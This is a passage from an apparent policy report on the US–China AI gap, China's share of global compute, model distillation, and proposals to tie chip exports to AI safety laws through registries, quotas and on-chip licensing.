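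The choice of test explains part of this spread. Developers can tune models to public benchmarks, either deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones and by eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that the shortest published lags understate the gap. AISI's newest results also suggest this. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro matches an American model from June on three simulated networks, a lag of about four months. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits, so this result may understate what the company can do.

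The gap in points and the lag in months can also change independently. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, longer than the four-month lag, so the frontier must have risen faster in 2026, or in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points grows that day while the lag in months stays the same.

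Percentage gaps are even less informative. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's estimate of a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3% in October, also a record low. These numbers depend on the test, and a 3% gap could represent a month's work or a year's.

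Lags calculated from release dates don't account for unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies can measure the resulting error. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 running internally two months before its release, K3.1 Pro's lag would rise from 64 days to about 125. Chinese companies hold models back too, but American ones have recently had more safety and legal reasons to delay. The true lag is therefore probably longer than the public one, though any particular correction would be hard to justify.

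### Shares of the world's compute

Chinese developers have kept this close with a small share of the world's chips. According to the customs-based estimate that Epoch AI publishes, 72% of chips since 2022 have ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Counting by owner gives a similar result. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the total.

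China's share can also be calculated from estimates of its stock. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents:

| Chips counted for China | H100-equivalents | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 million | 7% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 11% |
| The same, plus chips used abroad | 2.2 to 2.4 million | 13–14% |

The last row has the weakest evidence, because nobody has published good figures on renting compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies do not disclose how much compute their Chinese customers use.

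To convert chips into H100-equivalents, analysts divide each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk explains, and ignore memory, links between chips and software. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 even though it reads from memory faster, so the total understates how useful China's many H20s are for serving users. It probably overstates the value of Huawei's chips, because their software is immature.

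China's chips are also spread thinly across data centres and companies, which national shares don't show. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If DeepSeek has 20,000 chips and they are about as fast as H100s, it has less than half a percent of Google's compute.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

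The most detailed testimony is a leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with DeepSeek's investors in May 2026. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), Liang said a shortage of compute was the main thing keeping Chinese laboratories from catching up. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript (Fortune, 2026). But DeepSeek then suspended a further round of fundraising, partly because the reports of his comments had annoyed Liang, which suggests that at least some of the comments were real.

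Liang had an interest in blaming chips. DeepSeek had just raised 50 billion yuan, according to The Lowdown, and a shortage of compute helps justify raising money. It is also a more comfortable explanation for a lag than weak research. However, DeepSeek made a similar point outside of fundraising. Its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its smaller training compute.

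Chinese executives were equally cautious at a conference in Beijing in January 2026, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said American companies could put huge amounts of compute into research, while serving customers used up most of his.

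Statements to shareholders carry more weight, because misleading them has legal consequences:

- Tencent said in November 2025 that its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because it could not get enough AI chips.
- Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same month that it could not install servers as fast as customers' orders grew.
- Zhipu disclosed before its share sale in Hong Kong that computing services took up about 70% of its research spending in 2024.

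Some companies rationed their services. DeepSeek stopped selling new API credit for almost three weeks in February 2025, and Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026. DeepSeek also raised its prices several times over in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune's *DeepSeek*. But Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which would be surprising if it had no spare capacity. The delays to DeepSeek's R2 and Zhipu's next flagship are more consistent with a shortage, but neither company has publicly blamed chips.

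At the Shanghai conference in July, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories were managing the chip shortage and no longer treated it as a crisis. The laboratories still wanted more high-end chips, but they had reorganised their work around having too few.

### Four explanations for the short lag

Chinese developers may have stayed close to the frontier through better algorithms, old chips, foreign chips or copying. Chinese-made chips may also have begun to help, if Meituan trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. All of these probably contribute, and the controls affect each differently.

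**Efficient algorithms.** V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so each token takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would if every parameter were active. DeepSeek also did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. Chip controls can't remove this knowledge, but it doesn't give China a lasting advantage, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies can apply them to many more chips.

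DeepSeek's V3 and R1 depended on chips from before the bans. As training runs have grown, those chips have become a much weaker explanation for Chinese frontier models than they were in 2025.

**Chips in other countries.** If the White House is right about Thailand, Moonshot pretrained K3 on chips outside China and did not have to overcome the hardware gap for that model. The November rule on remote access is the first serious test of how much Chinese labs depend on such chips.

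In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves compute because the difficult search for good answers was already done in training the stronger model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47% on a mathematics competition, compared with 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on 800,000 examples written mostly by R1.

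DeepSeek distilled its own model in that case, and American companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

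Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks with the US in July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek has denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models for R1, though it acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

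Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. American companies would like less competition, and US officials can use distillation to explain why Chinese models are only slightly behind without admitting that the chip controls are weak. Still, there is decent evidence that distillation happens. McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and has a similar style to Fable. That could partly come from Claude's answers on public web pages, which were very common by 2026.

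Distillation probably cannot replace pretraining, because it supplies too little data. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Moonshot had collected more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. At 5,000 tokens each, that would be 17 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is still a lot of data for post-training, where Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot is closest to the frontier. Distillation also involves a delay, because rivals must release a model before a company can learn from it. The company can follow its rivals closely this way, but it will find it hard to pass them.

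### Does a short lag mean the controls failed?

Consider the training compute of some models from 2025 beside their scores on Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 (July) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (August) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Moonshot's K2 Thinking scored almost as high as Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. Effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year, so a developer with equally good algorithms and this little compute should have trailed GPT-5 by about 12 months and Grok 4 by about 21. On Epoch AI's scores, K2 Thinking was only about seven months behind the first American model to reach its level, OpenAI's o3. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but errors in them alone can't explain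 such a large difference between the expected and actual lag. Moonshot made up for the missing compute through better methods, distillation or training aimed at the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain.

This counts against the controls if their purpose is to keep Chinese models far behind on tests. A gap of 16 times or more in training compute has produced a much smaller gap in test results than the simple model predicts. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is also surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead of open ones, given the difference in compute.

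The controls may still have held Chinese models back. Their effect is the difference between the models Moonshot and DeepSeek trained and those they would have trained with ten times the chips. Teams that achieve this much with so few chips might well have led the world with more, so a three-month lag could represent a large loss. Nobody knows how large the effect was, and people who are confident in either direction are mostly assuming the answer.

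Raschka finds that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, nearly twice K3.1 Pro's lag. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, so research skill and priorities clearly matter as well as chips. Even a long Chinese lag would therefore not by itself prove that the controls work.

The size of the lag also matters differently for commerce and security. A three-month lead may be worth billions commercially. On security, AISI's results mean that anyone can now download a model with the cyberattack ability that only a closed American model had in June. A delay of a few months gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not prevent China from getting the ability.

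### Do reported shortages mean they worked?

Liang's complaint, which supporters of the controls often quote as proof of success, shows only that DeepSeek wants more compute. Other developers do too, including American ones that face no export controls. A shortage is evidence that the controls work only if it is worse than it would have been without them.

Low revenue and China's own import restrictions may also explain why Chinese AI companies have fewer chips than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. At that income, most of them could not have bought as many chips as American companies even without export controls. The Chinese government also kept out most of the H200s that the US government was willing to sell in 2026.

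Tencent's statement is the best evidence against the view that a lack of money held Chinese developers back. The company had the money and planned to spend it on chips, but could not get them. By late 2025, however, the American and Chinese governments were both restricting supply, so the American rules don't fully explain the shortage.

### Users, agents and experiments

The lag in test scores may be the wrong place to look for the main effect of a chip shortage, because testing a model takes very little compute. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model writes 50,000 tokens on each. An H200 serving a 70-billion-parameter model can write about 480 tokens a second in total. The work then takes:

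50,000,000 ÷ 480 ≈ 104,000 seconds, or 29 hours on one chip

Serving the same model to the public takes far more:

| Use | Tokens per second | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, 10,000 tokens a day each | 1.2 million | 2,400 |
| 1 million agents, 50 tokens a second each | 50 million | 104,000 |

The figure in the second row is higher than the total number of H200s that Nvidia seems to have shipped to China in 2026. A model as large as K3 would need many more. On Artificial Analysis' office tasks, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Two countries could therefore have equally good models while one runs ten times as many copies and gets more work done, whether that work is writing software, finding security flaws or answering customers' questions.

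A shortage of chips also limits experiments. A laboratory with 20,000 chips that needs 15,000 for its customers has 5,000 left for research and the next training run. It can either give its customers worse service or try fewer ideas. Lin complained about this choice.

Having fewer users may also slow training. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects closed laboratories to gain an advantage from reinforcement learning on feedback from their own users, and collecting that feedback requires a large service. He thinks the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability. A company that cannot serve many customers earns less, so it has less to spend on whatever chips suppliers are allowed to sell it.

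## Making chip exports depend on AI safety laws

Most American chip controls restrict buyers according to their country. Some legislators and researchers would instead allow AI hardware exports to any country, friendly or hostile, only if it regulated AI strictly enough. They aim to limit dangerous AI everywhere, including in the United States. No government has adopted such a rule, but two bills in Congress contain versions of it.

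### The moratorium bill's export ban

The more detailed version is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a set of AI laws and expressly ended the moratorium. The halt would cover sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts, enough to power about 6,500 modern AI chips, if they have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

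Section 4 extends the policy abroad. From the day the bill became law, the commerce secretary "shall prohibit the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other large-scale training or use of AI models, in any country without laws "comparable to the laws described in section 3(b)(1)". Those are the laws that Congress itself would have to pass before lifting the moratorium. They would have to ensure that:

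- the government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of affected communities

Probably no country meets this standard today. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not require government approval before release. China comes closer to requiring such approval, because its regulators review public chatbots before launch, though largely for political content. The United Arab Emirates does not allow trade unions, so it would struggle to promise union jobs. A country with strict rules on dangerous models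 could therefore lose its chip supply because of its labour or planning laws.

The ban would also cover much more than existing controls. It has no speed threshold like the total processing performance (TPP) limits, and it applies to networking and storage equipment as well as processors. It has no exemption for allies or American companies abroad. If Microsoft wanted 10,000 B300s for a data centre in Dublin, the commerce secretary would first have to determine that Irish or European law was comparable. The bill does not define "comparable", so the secretary could approve weak laws or reject nearly all of them, depending on their view of the ban.

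The moratorium would also stop new data centres in the United States, so Nvidia would have few lawful customers for AI chips anywhere until governments began passing the required laws. Together, the two halves of the bill would nearly freeze new compute from American-designed chips worldwide.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day Sanders introduced it. In May, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the last action. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

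### The export line in the superintelligence bill

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules for it. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

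Its export provision is looser than the March bill's. American policy would be to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would have to work with the State Department on such agreements, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The summary describes no automatic export ban and no test for foreign laws, so a president could plausibly claim to comply by keeping the present controls on China.

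Officials would also have trouble deciding which exports to stop, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. The bill bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of these traits is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors believe current models already have. If export officials applied the same standard, they would have grounds to refuse chips to every frontier developer in the world.

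Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill for the next Congress, aimed at AI that designs and builds better AI.

### From a pause at home to controls abroad

The case for attaching export controls to a domestic pause has four steps:

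1. If the United States restricts AI development at home, developers will move it abroad.
2. To train the largest models there, they will need American-designed chips.
3. The United States can withhold those chips.
4. Governments that want the chips will adopt similar rules.

There is good evidence that rules can change where companies train models. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia when they could not get the best chips at home, and American companies already have permission to fill data centres in the Emirates with chips. How much training would move abroad depends on the kind of pause. The March bill regulates buildings, so developers could keep training in existing American data centres and would go abroad mainly to expand. Because the September bill regulates people and companies, an American laboratory might not escape it by renting servers in Abu Dhabi, but a foreign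 competitor could hire the laboratory's researchers.

The second step is weakest for China. Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in 2026, roughly 5% of Nvidia's output. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 71,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed for nine months. Even if Chinese chips deliver only half their rated speed in training, one year's production could support seven such runs at once. Withholding American chips could keep China from training much larger models for some years, but not from training models as large as the biggest of 2025. The March bill applies to hardware for use in AI, not to the machines that make chips, so it would not directly slow Chinese chipmaking, and Washington would still need its existing controls on those machines.

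Other countries also have chips already. If 28% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States, about 4.8 million H100-equivalents were there at the end of 2025. In about ten weeks, the Nusajaya site in Malaysia alone could match the compute used to train Grok 4. These chips will wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 faults in the chips or their memory over 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. At that rate, half the chips would still work after seven years even if nobody could repair them.

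Better algorithms would make the old chips more useful in the meantime. If the number of operations needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a result that takes 71,000 H100s today would take about 2,600 in three years. Progress might slow during a freeze, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but an export ban would still gain governments less time each year unless they also lowered the limits on training.

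The last step depends on how badly other governments want the chips. The Gulf states changed suppliers and promised investment to get them, so the offer can clearly change policy. But under Sanders's bill, governments would have to rewrite their labour, energy and planning laws, including those of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. Poland and the Baltic states resented far milder treatment under the AI Diffusion rule. If the Dutch government responded by relaxing controls on ASML's sales to China, the United States would lose much of what keeps Chinese chip output low.

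When one supplier sets export conditions alone, buyers can turn to another, as India did with nuclear fuel. A 1978 American law required most countries that bought American nuclear fuel or reactors to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. India refused, the United States stopped supplying its Tarapur power station, and France took over the supply in 1982. The main supplier countries did not agree on the same condition until 1992. No chipmaker can yet replace Nvidia, but a government that lost access to American chips would have good reason to help Huawei try.

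### "China will not stop"

ITIF, a Washington think tank, opposes the United States pausing first. Its president, Daniel Castro, responded to the September bill by arguing that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". If so, an American ban would give China the lead without removing the danger.

Castro's statement does not discuss restricting chip exports, which is the sponsors' answer to this problem, but his argument is still powerful when those restrictions are included. A pause would stop American progress immediately, while export controls would only slow China's, so China would catch up and might then pull ahead. Banning sales to most of the world would also take away the revenue that pays for Nvidia's next generation of chips, and with it the technological lead that makes other countries want American hardware. After a few years, the United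 States might no longer have the best models or much bargaining power.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about the pause because they see the risk differently. Castro calls many of the worst dangers speculative, and if they are, giving up a lead to avoid them is a bad trade. The bill's supporters include an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who fear a catastrophe on the current path. If nobody can control superintelligence, it matters much less which country builds it, and even a few years' delay could be very valuable.

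A pause that took effect only when China joined would answer most of ITIF's objection. The March bill's findings lean toward this kind of conditional pause. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporting a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

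### Quotas and chip registries

Researchers have proposed several versions of such an agreement. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that join them, and keep chips from countries that would undercut the rules. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. Like Sanders's bill, O'Keefe's plan makes access to chips conditional on AI regulation, but it gives other countries a better reason to join.

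Members could divide up compute by quota. Suppose a country has a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents and already owns 80,000. If it retires 5,000, exporters may sell it up to 25,000 more. The Diffusion rule's country allowances worked somewhat like this, but the US set them unilaterally and counted only licensed imports rather than all the chips a country owned.

To enforce a quota, members would need a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location, updated whenever a chip is sold or retired. Registering new American-designed chips would be fairly easy, since nearly all pass through a handful of factories. Older chips would be harder to register because their owners would have to declare them, and owners of smuggled chips in China might hide them. China would also have to open Huawei's production to foreign inspectors, or other members could not trust its numbers.

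The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, drafted a much stricter agreement in 2025, to be led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring above 10²². Beam's pretraining and DeepSeek-V3 each used more than three times the upper limit, while the much smaller EngGPT2 would have been allowed with monitoring. The draft also requires clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in monitored facilities. At 30% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need nearly seven years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 24 days to reach 10²². A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model but not a frontier one.

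That limit is low enough to bring university laboratories and small companies under inspection. A higher limit would be easier to negotiate, but better algorithms would make it ineffective sooner.

### Limits built into the chips

A registry shows who owns a chip, but the owner could still use the chip for a banned training run. Some researchers therefore want the hardware to enforce the agreement.

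A 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describes two ways to do this. One is an expiring licence, a signed permit held on the chip that allows a certain amount of use. When the permit ran out, the chip would stop or slow down. If permits lasted 30 days, the other members could refuse to renew them for a country that broke the agreement, and all its chips would stop within a month. This would take effect much faster than a halt in sales, which leaves a buyer's existing chips running.

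The other design, called a fixed set, lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a preselected group of other chips. A company could buy many such groups to serve customers, but the slow links between them would make a large pretraining run inefficient. The slow links would affect reinforcement learning less.

James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more flexible system in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A second processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case, monitor the chip's activity and enforce rules that members could update. It could confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model or its data. The design would be open source so every member could check it for back doors.

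In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on any one device. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some are built into chips, some use separate monitors attached to chips, and some rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Separate monitors matter because they might work with chips already in use. But the researchers note that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or need much more testing.

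| Component | What exists |
|---|---|
| Chip registry | Sellers' own sales records, but no shared register |
| Location checks | Early versions for Nvidia chips |
| Software that recognises AI training | Tests with cooperative data centres |
| Secure meter inside the chip | No working prototype |
| Expiring licences | Related commercial technology, such as paid activation of features on Intel server chips |
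| Tamper-resistant case with a rule-checking processor | Published designs |

Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would not be widespread until the early 2030s, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to depend mostly on inspectors, power records and declarations until then.

Nvidia's one well-known attempt to restrict how customers used its chips is not encouraging. In 2021 it sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weeks later Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 mining programs could fully bypass the version of the limit used on most later cards. A government trying to build a frontier model would have far more money and skill than the people who attacked the limit to mine cryptocurrency.

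Governments would also have to agree on who controls the permits. If only the United States could renew them, it could shut down every other member's AI industry, and China would almost certainly refuse those terms. If renewal needed both governments' approval, either could shut down the other's chips during a dispute over Taiwan. A majority vote would protect against a single hostile member but not against a coalition. Longer permits would reduce this danger, but they would also give a country that broke the agreement more time to train models before its chips stopped.

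### Winning a race or securing an agreement

The US government does not currently offer China chips in return for safety rules. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. Trump's nominee to run export controls promised in July to keep advanced American technology from aiding adversaries' military ambitions, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, who promoted the AI OVERWATCH Act, compared chip sales to giving an enemy "your best weapons and technologies" in wartime, according to his office (2026).

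Washington and Beijing are nevertheless talking about AI safety. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that same week, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting left their technology competition unresolved. Some members of Congress want to go further. Seventeen senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, called for "basic inspections and safety standards".

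China says publicly that it wants cooperation on safety and an end to the chip controls. In *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), Ambassador Xie Feng proposed that the two countries "jointly install guardrails and brakes". Days after the summit, the foreign ministry backed continued talks but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

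BIS then released its rule on remote access in the same month as the planned dialogue. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and an unjustified suppression of China's high-tech industries, and complained that it contradicted understandings between the two sides. China would probably have objected to any such rule, but Chinese officials might understandably doubt that Washington wants a treaty when American leaders talk about winning and tighten the controls during negotiations.

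Export controls work as leverage only if the other country knows what it must do to get them lifted and believes that they would then be lifted. The United States has made China no such promise. Its official reasons for the controls are China's military, China's surveillance and the American lead, so even a perfect Chinese safety law would not make it legal to sell a B300 there. Sanders's March bill has faults, but it sets a condition that China could in principle meet.

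Even a clear offer might not be worth much to Beijing. Chinese officials turned away most of the H200s offered in 2026, and they will be even warier of chips with foreign permits built into them. They might value other concessions more, such as an end to the controls on chipmaking machines, but Washington would find those very hard to take back if China later broke the agreement.

China also has leverage. It responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The White House was still trying to restore normal supplies at the September summit. In October, China announced plans to curb technology exports, including AI, on national security grounds, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). An agreement might therefore have to cover both countries' restrictions.

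The United States has the most to offer in trading chips for a treaty while Huawei is short of memory, a shortage that could ease by 2030 if Chinese memory makers do well. But a government that believes it is winning has little reason to accept limits on itself. By the time the United States wants those limits, its chips may be worth much less to China.
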